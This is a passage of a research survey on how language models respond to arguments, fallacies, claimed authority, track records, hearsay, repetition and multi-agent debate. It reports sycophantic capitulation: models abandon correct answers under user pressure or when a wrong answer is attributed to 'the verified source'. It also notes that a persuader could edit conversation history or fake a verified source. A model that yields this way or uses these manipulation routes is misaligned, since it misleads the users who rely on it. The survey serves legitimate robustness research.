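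They then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed, compared with an edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that named the question the text addressed raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the style more objective or technical, had no effect or lowered it.

This is only partly a failure, though Wan and colleagues saw it as a failure to judge text as people do. A neutral tone adds no support to a claim, so a model can safely ignore it. References and further information can add support, so ignoring them is more worrying. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which tests models on conflicting evidence, also warns that sensitivity to cues doesn't guarantee trustworthy judgement.

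The finding about relevance has held up. Kawada and Kellis gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and it accepted 86% of them. When they put the same numbers in the same position but presented them as answers to unrelated problems, it accepted 33%. Hao and colleagues' comparison of wrong explanations with generic text also supports this finding.

Later work casts doubt on the apparent indifference to style. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which the framing of a rationale, institutional labels and the authority of a source changed how models weighed evidence. Kim and Khashabi's 60-point gap between two ways of naming the same answer is further evidence that style matters. But the settings were very different. Wan and colleagues showed models both sides together, as documents without an address or a date, whereas Kim and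 Khashabi's models faced an objection from a user. Even in 2024 the pattern wasn't universal, because a paragraph's similarity to the question predicted the choices of every model except GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which paragraphs won, so they are a poor guide to what will change a model's answer.

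### Sound and fallacious arguments

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) compared persuaders who used logical reasoning with persuaders who used fallacies. Across all three repetitions of a debate, the fallacious persuader convinced GPT-4 in 56% of cases and the logical one in 37%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 17% and 10%. Flawed reasoning was more persuasive than logical reasoning, at least for these early models. But the debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer, and Shen and colleagues object that changing sides on such a topic isn't necessarily a mistake. The fallacious arguments may also have been more forceful in other ways.

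Shen and colleagues used factual questions instead and found that larger models resisted fallacious arguments better. Averaged over ten kinds of fallacy, the smallest Llama 3.1 model avoided the wrong answer through three successive arguments 60% of the time, the middle one 70% and the largest 77%. Equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through the argument, was especially effective against the Llama 3.1 models. On one set of questions, the largest withstood it only 19% of the time, compared with 92% for DeepSeek-V3.

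Another model had also added invented facts to the arguments to make them more convincing, so a false premise could have misled a receiver that noticed the logical error. The results show that these arguments can overturn correct answers but don't isolate the effect of bad logic.

### Mistaking a plausible conclusion for a valid argument

One reason a model may miss bad logic is that it confuses whether a conclusion follows with whether the conclusion is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Here is a valid argument with an implausible conclusion:

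> All mammals can fly.
> All whales are mammals.
> Therefore, all whales can fly.

The argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises. If every mammal can fly and every whale is a mammal, then every whale can fly. The argument is still unsound, because the first premise is false.

The following argument has a true conclusion but is invalid: all whales are animals, all mammals are animals, and therefore all whales are mammals. If we replace "whales" with "sparrows", both premises remain true but the conclusion becomes false.

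Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 arguments of this kind and asked ten models whether each was valid. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-32B judged correctly when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step.

| Argument | Answered at once | Reasoned step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
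| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The researchers measured the influence of plausibility by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For the immediate answers this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(100.0 - 60.9) + (98.0 - 67.5)] = 34.8 \text{ points}$$

With step-by-step reasoning the effect fell to 9.6 points. In Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.3 to 1.4.

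Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, and averaged them separately for the arguments it labelled valid and those it labelled invalid. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction representing validity, and found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two other concepts, the similarity to validity was close to zero. Adding the truth direction to the activations could change whether a model labelled an argument valid, so the overlap affects its judgements.

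This confusion is more dangerous when an invalid argument supports something the receiver already finds plausible. When it answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B accepted nearly a third of such arguments as valid. A receiver that wrongly rejects a valid argument for flying whales as invalid is still right not to believe in them.

### Formal logic and everyday reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with three ordinary models on 200 short inferences. Standard logic and everyday judgement disagree on some of these. Standard logic permits the inference from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which most people would reject. Most people infer from "You may have cake or fruit"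 that they may have cake, but standard logic does not allow it.

The reasoning models were nearly perfect where classical logic and everyday judgement agreed. Where the two disagreed, these models tended to follow classical logic. For example, classical logic counts any "if" statement with a false first part as true, so the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" is formally valid. The reasoning models almost never rejected inferences of this kind. Ordinary models that reasoned step by step were often closer to everyday judgement.

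When Ozeki and colleagues asked for strict formal logic, most models complied almost completely. The models shifted only partly towards everyday judgement when asked for it, and two of the reasoning models still followed formal logic about half the time. Specialists in logic decided which answers matched everyday judgement, so a broader group of people might disagree with some of those labels.

These results fit those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Longer reasoning seems to make a model focus more on an argument's form and less on its content. That helps with syllogisms, where only the form should count, but hurts where the ordinary meaning of the words matters. Formal validity is therefore an incomplete standard for a good argument, and a model that applies it strictly can approve an argument whose conclusion has nothing to do with its premises. Ozeki and colleagues asked only for verdicts,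 so their results don't show whether such arguments would also persuade a model.

Models also make some of the same logical mistakes as people. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems that should mislead people. In a problem of the same type, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But about 60% of people say yes, because Sally's king matches the first possibility.

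Across 38 models, those rated higher on Chatbot Arena tended to have a larger share of errors that matched the predicted human fallacies, although the correlation was modest (0.36). The rating had no clear link to overall correctness. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, so we can infer little from the results about how accurate current models are. But if the pattern persists, people who check a model's judgements may overlook its errors because they are prone to the same ones. Many models also committed fewer fallacies when the order of the premises was reversed, although the order doesn't affect which conclusions follow logically.

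### Weighing scientific evidence

Scientific evidence usually makes a conclusion more or less likely without proving it, so a reader has to judge how much each result should count. Models at least tend to adjust their confidence in the right direction. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), evidence that helped confirm the right answer raised every model's confidence on every dataset.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used real biological data to test whether models adjust their estimates by the right amount in response to evidence. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. For each hypothesis, a model read up to 16 related experimental results and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The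 researchers withheld the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the higher probability to the true one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were poor as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better. Their estimates were generally too low. Telling the models to start from 50% helped somewhat but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

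To see how much each result moved a model, Igoe and colleagues measured the change in the log-odds of its estimate:

$$w_k = \ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \ln\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the probability after *k* results. Supporting results raised the estimates on average, refuting ones lowered them and inconclusive ones had little effect. But every model overreacted. Multiplying a model's changes by a factor β would make them the right size on average. For Qwen3-30B without step-by-step reasoning, β was 0.13. If this model moved from 50% to 80% after a result, it should have moved only to about 55%. The two frontier models overreacted less. Further training that rewarded accurate probabilities raised the Qwen model's β to 0.89, close to the ideal of 1.

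The models also misjudged which results mattered most. Compared with an expert ranking, they all gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same genetic variant. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 favoured broad summaries over specific measurements. The error about genetic variants resembles what Wan and colleagues found, because evidence about the right variant looks relevant even when it has little bearing on the hypothesis. Overreaction also helps a persuader who selects evidence, since a few true results from one side could move a model much too far.

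### Recognising a flaw and resisting it

A model that can find the flaw in an argument may still change its answer because of it, so testers have to measure a model's ability to recognize flawed arguments separately from its ability to resist them. The models Kim and Khashabi tested often rejected, in a side-by-side comparison, arguments they accepted from a user. Kawada and Kellis found a much larger gap between the two abilities in twelve open-weight models.

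Their clearest test used a type of logic puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. The puzzle lists many conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and asks for a combination of true and false values that meets all of them. The researchers gave each model a faulty combination and asked whether it was correct. When they could show their working, eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of the faulty combinations. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to solve the puzzle and presented the same combination as a suggestion from a user or a software tool. The models then adopted 93–100% of the combinations they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty combination when asked to check it, but adopted all of them when asked to solve the puzzle.

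Kawada and Kellis conclude that a model can judge an answer correctly without that judgement influencing what it does. A simpler possibility is that many of the models never checked the suggestion while solving the puzzle. Ten of the twelve could not reliably tell good combinations from faulty ones when they had to give a one-word verdict without any working. In later tests on scientific problems, most models used almost none of the space they had for working. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. It adopted wrong suggestions 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, but when it could work through the problem, the rate fell from 45% to 21% as it did more working.

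Failure to check can't explain everything, though. In the arithmetic problems, the last digit sometimes shows that an answer is wrong. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 is impossible, whereas 137 passes this test despite being wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's activations encoded whether a suggested number had the right last digit. But when the researchers altered the activations along the direction that encoded this, the model's answers hardly changed, so the information was present but had little effect on them. The same intervention did change Gemma-4-E4B's answers.

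Llama's verdicts after answering were no more reliable, and followed the answer it had given. Before answering, it called 58 of 60 suggested numbers correct. Without any intervention, it then adopted 28 of them and afterwards called 29 correct. When the researchers replaced part of its internal state so that it adopted none, it afterwards called all 60 incorrect.

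## Who is said to be speaking: authority, track record and authorship

Most messages come with some sign of who wrote them. A user may claim to be a doctor, a search tool may return a page marked as verified, and a model working with others may see how often each has been right. Such information can change the model's answer even if the argument stays the same.

### When deferring to a source is rational

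Suppose a receiver has to choose between answers X and Y, and a source that is right a share *r* of the time chooses Y. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of Y against X by *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y)}{P(X)}\ \text{(after)} = \ln\frac{P(Y)}{P(X)}\ \text{(before)} + \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The unit on this scale is the logit, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An answer should gain 1.39 logits if its source is right 80% of the time, and nothing if the source is right half the time. If the source is right only 40% of the time, the answer should lose 0.41 logits, so the receiver should consider it slightly less likely than before.

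A receiver that is 90% sure of X starts at −2.20 logits for Y. Learning that the 80%-accurate source chose Y raises this to −0.81, or a 31% chance of Y. The receiver should become less confident but keep its answer. If the two err independently, it should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence in X.

An author's track record adds nothing to an argument if the receiver can check every step, as in a short proof. The record still matters when the argument rests on an experiment that the receiver can't inspect, because it is evidence about whether the premises are true. A title such as "professor" is mainly a clue to someone's record, so it should count for little once the receiver knows the record.

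*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report about it. A source's title mostly appeals to the first and its stated track record to the second. Both appear in a prompt only as text, so a dishonest persuader can make up either.

An informant's accuracy on one subject may also fail to make a model trust them on another. To test this, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave fictional informants controlled accuracy records and had them offer natural or spiritual explanations of the same event. The task didn't treat either explanation as correct, so a model that relied less on the record for spiritual claims wasn't making a factual error.

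A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement. The first problem seems serious for real sources. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

### Track record and status

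Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared titles with track records in three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The receiver had previously answered X and then read another agent's argument for Y. Just before it answered, the researchers computed what they call the adoption margin:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

The margin is on the same log-odds scale as above, computed from the model's own probabilities for the two options. A positive margin means the receiver favours Y.

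The prompt described the other agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The table shows how much the descriptions moved the margin, in logits.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor, record unknown | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
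| From poor to strong record, member of the public | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

For a receiver undecided between X and Y, the better record would raise the probability of Y from 50% to 64% in Qwen, 71% in Llama and 87% in Gemma. The professorship would raise it to 52% in Qwen and 69% in Gemma, and leave it at 50% in Llama.

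The first two rows come from swapping internal states. Batra and colleagues recorded a model's internal state under one description, inserted it while the model was processing the other, and measured the change in the margin. The comparison somewhat favours track record, because track record varied from bad to good while status varied only from ordinary to good. But when the researchers rescaled the two internal changes to the same size, track record still had 3.7 times the effect of status in Qwen and 1.4 times in Gemma. The estimate for Llama was 14.3 times, but the interval ran from 7 to 70.

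Qwen's internal state encoded the title, but the title had little influence on the answer. A simple statistical readout of that state could tell professors from members of the public, ranking a random pair correctly 85% of the time. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B encoded whether a number had the right last digit but hardly used that information.

This ordering is the rational one. When the record was poor, being a professor made almost no difference in Qwen (+0.01) and slightly lowered trust in Gemma (−0.10) and Llama (−0.38). It is harder to tell whether the models gave the record enough weight. If "strong" means right 80% of the time and "poor" means 40%, changing the record from poor to strong should make a difference of about 1.8 logits, which only Gemma reached. But the models also had an argument to assess, so they should have relied less on the record.

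Batra and colleagues combined every description with both strong and weak arguments, so they could have tested this last point, but they report no comparison between the two. Their experiment shows that stated reliability matters more than a title, but not whether either matters less when the argument is good.

### Answers, reasons and the receiver's own words

The same researchers also ran debates in which three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's responses and answered again. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. To find out which part of a response influenced the copy reading it, they took cases where that copy disagreed with at least one of the others, and showed it only the others' final answers, only their reasoning, or both.

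In Qwen, the answers alone moved the margin by 0.59 logits, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full messages by 1.95. If a receiver gave Y a 25% chance and X 75%, these shifts would raise Y to 38%, 55% and 70% respectively. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the summed effect of the two parts in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. For Llama, Batra and colleagues report the share only on questions of value, where it was 66%.

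The reasoning therefore accounted for most of the persuasive effect, in line with Kim and Khashabi's finding that fuller reasoning made formal objections more effective. However, the researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer, so the remaining reasoning could still reveal it. The reasoning was also longer than the answer alone, and the researchers did not separate good reasoning from bad. The effects of the reasoning and the answer combined differently across models. Their sum roughly matched the effect of the whole message in Qwen, fell short of it by 0.69 logits in Llama, and exceeded it by 0.43 logits in Gemma.

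A model also gives more weight to text it takes to be its own. In these debates, each agent saw its previous response alongside those of its peers. Batra and colleagues swapped the responses without changing their wording, so that a peer's words appeared as the receiver's own earlier opinion and vice versa. Labelling a response as the receiver's own moved the margin towards it by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between 2.1 and 3.7. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt shifted the margin by about 0.03 logits or less.

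There is no good reason for this preference, since all the agents were copies of the same model and a response was no more likely to be right because the receiver had written it. The effect may help explain why models keep an earlier answer that is still in their context. A persuader who can edit the conversation history probably also gains an advantage by placing an argument in the model's own earlier turns.

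### Verified sources and expert endorsements

Batra and colleagues' models have only 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, and larger models can be very sensitive to claims of authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested five open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to "the verified source". The note overturned 45–88% of the right answers in seven of the eight models, but caused no increase in wrong answers in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

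In every open-weight model, a note worded as a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and one attributed to a verified source overturned the most, although both named the same wrong answer. A factual note in the same format that endorsed no answer overturned at most 2.9%.

This seems to conflict with the tiny effect of a professorship in Qwen and Llama. One difference is that "verified" implies somebody has checked this particular answer, which makes it more like a track record than a title. Another is that the trivia notes contained no argument, so the model had nothing else to assess. Titles can also matter when there is no argument. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) had people of different ranks, such as a medical student or a board-certified physician, endorse answers to questions in mathematics, law and medicine. When the endorsed answers were wrong, the loss of accuracy grew with the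 endorser's rank, from 2 percentage points to 36. When they were right, the gain in accuracy also grew with rank. Reasoning models were susceptible too.

We would expect a rise in both directions from a sensible but uncertain reader, since physicians know more medicine than students. Deference becomes a fault when an endorsement overrides something the model has good grounds to believe. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found the same preference in four models that saw earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models followed the experts most, including when the experts were wrong.

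Deferring to a source is also different from giving in to a user. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. On one measure, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the wrong answer 75% of the time when it came from the source and 25% when it came from the user. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that a credible outside source moved frontier models far more than the user did.

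The researchers tested whether the two kinds of deference share a mechanism by finding a direction for each in the models' activations, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity and truth, and removing one at a time. Removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 64–78 percentage points in three models, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11 points. The separation is incomplete, though, because in OLMo-3.1-32B removing the source direction also cut agreement with a wrong user by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did.

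Training a model to resist pressure from its users may therefore leave it vulnerable to a web page presented as verified. But as in Shen and colleagues' test of fallacies, a model could get a perfect score on this test by ignoring every source, so Kumar and Chopra recommend also measuring how well a model uses correct evidence.

### Does the label change how good the argument looks?

Authority might count as separate evidence for a conclusion, or it might make the reasoning itself seem better than it is. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) looked for the second effect in *Label Over Logic?*. They took comments on news articles and attributed them to a human, an AI, a human helped by an AI, or an AI helped by a human, or left them unlabeled. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Three models and 505 people rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5.

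The label made a large difference to people. They gave fallacious comments an average of 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when a human had supposedly written them, while their ratings of sound comments hardly depended on the label. The models' ratings depended on the fallacy and barely on the label:

| Rater | Sound comments | Fallacious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 |
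| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 |

This is some of the best evidence that models can assess an argument apart from its author. But whether a comment came from a human or an AI is a weaker cue than a claim of expertise, and the prompt asked specifically about logic. Kawada and Kellis showed that models that can spot a bad argument when asked may still adopt its conclusion when asked something else.

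Political sources had more effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) found that models rated an argument's strength differently depending on which organisation had supposedly made it. The effect depended on the argument's content, so a constant preference for some sources could not explain it. It was clearest when the argument didn't fit the source's expected position, as when a national-security argument was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. In their explanations, models marked down the argument's strength because they doubted that the source would really make it. One model said in some conversations that it should judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them, and in others that it should consider the source.

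Knowing who made an argument can help a reader decide whether to believe its conclusion, but it shouldn't change how strong the argument is judged to be when its premises are stated. A prompt that asks for a single score makes it easy for the model to confuse these two judgments.

### Facts and hearsay

People often pass on information without naming a source. Jhang tested how much difference this makes by giving models a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and another sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt presented that sentence either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". In both versions, the model estimated the probability that the statement was true.

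Jhang tested 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several small open models. Sentences presented as established facts moved the estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the configuration. In 13 of the 15, the effect of hearsay was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller, a reduction of 11–37% relative to the configuration's own average. An anonymous report therefore still had most of the effect of an established fact.

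Whether this is too much trust depends on how often "someone" is right. People mostly tell the truth about simple scenes in ordinary conversation, so a small discount is defensible. The items' labels gave only the direction an estimate should move, not how far, and Jhang does not claim that the models moved too far or too little.

Besides shrinking the changes, hearsay made estimates move the wrong way more often in all seven configurations that Jhang examined first. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. Some of these reversals are noise, since the estimates before and after came from separate calls, but in others the model rejected the report. In one scene about two college football players in a game, the extra sentence was that the players were all ten years old. A Gemma 4 model lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when it "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when someone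 had merely said it. Dismissing an implausible report is sensible, but ending up with a higher estimate than before is hard to justify.

### Answers that change before the reasoning

A receiver that changes its answer usually writes out its reasoning before giving the new one. To find out whether the reasoning produced the change, Batra and colleagues forced agents to choose an option after reading their peers' messages but before writing anything. They then compared this choice with the answer each agent gave after writing its reasoning in full.

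Among agents that changed their answer after reading peers' messages, the forced choice they made before writing anything already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. In a control condition called reflection, agents reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing any peers' messages. When those agents changed their answer, the forced choice matched the new one in only 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6% of cases.

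The method isn't simply biased towards early matches. Agents that kept their answer showed it from the start in 97–99% of cases. In Qwen, replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length left the gap between debate and reflection intact, but inserting the model's reasoning about a different question reduced it from 43 points to 5. Batra and colleagues conclude that text that merely looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the reduction came from the reflecting agents, whose early matches rose to 48%, while those of the debating agents fell only to 53%. Perhaps an agent that has to answer at once tends to repeat its last answer, and any intervening reasoning weakens that tendency. If so, the method partly explains the low rate in reflection. Also, an agent reading its peers' responses sees the new answer there, whereas one reflecting alone has to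 come up with it.

A receiver with an early match may still have used its peers' reasoning, since it had already read that reasoning and a model can process an argument while reading it. The peers' reasoning also had more influence than their answers. The experiment gives another reason to distrust a receiver's own explanation of its switch, because many receivers seem to have written their reasoning after the new answer had become likely. The test covered only questions with fixed options, and at least a third of the changes in each model weren't visible early.

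Batra and colleagues also traced how the influence travels inside the models. Language models usually bring in earlier text through attention, which lets the computation at each word draw on the words before it. Blocking attention to the peers' messages at every later point removed the whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary, which blocking attention doesn't remove. Using attention alone to trace who influenced such a model would therefore miss about a fifth of the influence.

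### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Agreement counts for less when the parties haven't reached their answers independently, and agents in a debate have read each other's.

Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with a majority vote on the first answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% in Qwen and also by 1.2 points in Gemma. In Llama it rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, too little to distinguish from chance, with a gain on safety questions and a loss of 4 points on knowledge questions. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama.

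Those two results use different baselines, which affects how much debate appears to help. Compared with reflection alone, the accuracy gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive, while Llama's was larger because reflection made its answers worse. If the evaluation had included unreadable first answers, debate would have appeared to add about three points, because each of those answers would have counted against the first vote.

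To measure how much independent information the group still contained, the researchers estimated the correlation ρ between the agents' correctness. It is zero if one agent's error says nothing about the others', and one if they are always right or wrong together. If each agent's correctness has variance σ², the variance of the average over three agents is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. For *n* independent agents it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

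$$n_{eff} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

If the correlation ρ between three agents is 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, debating groups were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent agents, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9. Groups that only reflected were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10.

A successful discussion can also produce a low number. If three agents pooled everything they knew and all reached the right answer, they would be perfectly correlated too. Here the loss of independence is a concern because the group's accuracy improved so little. The debates mostly brought everyone to the initial majority's answer. When agents who began split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. In Qwen, that share was the same whether the final answer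 was right or wrong.

Unanimous errors rose partly because the agents agreed more often. In the twelve-round runs, Qwen's agents all agreed on 99.3% of questions after debate and were unanimously wrong on 13.7% of those with a known answer. After reflection, the figures were 83.6% and 8.8%. If questions with a known answer reached agreement about as often as the rest, roughly 14% of unanimous answers were wrong after debate and 11% after reflection. The bigger loss is that the agents almost never disagreed after debate, so their disagreement could rarely be used to identify answers that needed checking. Anyone who wants to use disagreement this way has to record the agents' answers before they read each other's.

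## Repetition, number of voices and length

Three agents that have read each other's answers provide little more information than one. The same problem arises whenever a model sees one claim several times because a user restates it, several websites copy it, or a search tool returns different versions of the same article.

### What repetition should do

Suppose a receiver has no idea whether X or Y is right, and a source that is right 70% of the time chooses Y. The odds of Y against X rise from even to 7 to 3, which is a 70% chance. Each further source of the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, as long as its errors are independent of the others'. With *k* such sources the odds are

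$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{k}$$

which for three sources gives 12.7 to 1, or about 93%. Three copies of one source's report leave the chance at 70%, because the copies would agree with the original whether it was right or wrong.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the intermediate case, in which one source makes several separate measurements. Suppose the receiver had no prior view of the source's accuracy and knows only that it has been right six times and wrong twice. Its expected accuracy is then (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), again 70%. Three agreeing measurements from this source count for slightly less than agreement among three separate sources, because if the source is less accurate than its record suggests, all three measurements are less reliable.

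| Reports in favour of Y | Odds of Y | Chance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three copies of that report | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three separate measurements by one source | 8.4 to 1 | 89% |
| Three independent sources | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating copies as independent, and engineers who combine readings from many sensors call it "data incest". People make this mistake too. Psychologists have found that an opinion can seem widely held because one person keeps repeating it.

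A receiver often can't tell whether reports are copies. If it initially thinks copying and independence are equally likely, three agreeing reports should bring its confidence to 76%, much nearer to the 70% justified by copies than the 93% justified by independent reports. Agreement is some evidence of copying, because copies always agree and independent sources often don't. A small rise in confidence after repetition of unclear origin is therefore reasonable.

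### Repeated assertion, with and without reasons

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues compared bare assertion with six kinds of appeal. Their benchmark, DuET-PD, has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) and 946 from SALAD-Bench (a safety collection, limited here to questions with a single safe answer). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A simulated user sent three messages, arguing for a plausible wrong answer if the model had first answered correctly and for the right answer if it hadn't. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation history.

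Every message stated that the correct answer was actually a particular option. The repetition condition used only this statement, while the other conditions added an appeal that was newly worded each time. The table shows the percentage of answers that had switched after three messages, averaged over both sets of questions.

| What followed the assertion | Closed, to right | Closed, to wrong | Open, to right | Open, to wrong |
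|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | 78.1 | 32.2 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Evidence | 85.8 | 40.9 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Logic | 85.4 | 40.3 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Endorsement by an authority | 84.2 | 40.2 | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Endorsement by an expert | 82.0 | 38.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Positive emotion | 79.6 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| Negative emotion | 80.9 | 34.7 | 81.2 | 65.9 |

The bare assertion, which gives no reason, changed the open models' answers at least as often as any appeal did. Most of that switching must come from pressure or from reliance on the user's word. Some reliance is reasonable, but a model that gives up three quarters of its right answers on someone's word relies on it far too much.

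Reasons did make a difference to the two closed models. Evidence raised their correction rate by 7.7 points, logic by 7.4 and authority by 6.2, but the same appeals raised their error rate by 8.7, 8.1 and 8.0 points. In signal detection terms, evidence made the models more willing to switch (λ fell from −0.16 to −0.42) but hardly better at choosing when to do so (*d′* rose only from 1.24 to 1.30). Kim and Khashabi's formal objections had much the same effect. However, people did not rate the appeals in DuET-PD, so some of those for wrong answers may have been quite convincing.

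Tan and colleagues suggest that small models can't process complex appeals. Perhaps an appeal for a wrong answer also gives a model something to find fault with, while a bare claim doesn't. That could explain why appeals misled the open models slightly less often, but not why appeals also corrected those models slightly less often.

Averages over the two sets of questions hide large differences between them. Across all seven kinds of message, GPT-4o abandoned an average of 51% of its right answers on the exam questions and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. On the safety questions, it abandoned only 12% and corrected only 26%. Five of the seven open models were easier to mislead than to correct about safety.

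The label "repetition" is slightly misleading, because the messages in every condition repeated the claim. The comparison therefore measures what an appeal adds to a repeated claim, not what repetition adds. The first message generally had the largest effect, which suggests that stating the claim once accounted for most of the persuasion.

### The same falsehood fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested repetition over much longer conversations. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their three experiments on seven models. In one, they put each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", to each model 50 times in a row. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. It affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5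 Pro and under 1.5% for each of the other five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in four replies, or 0.08%.

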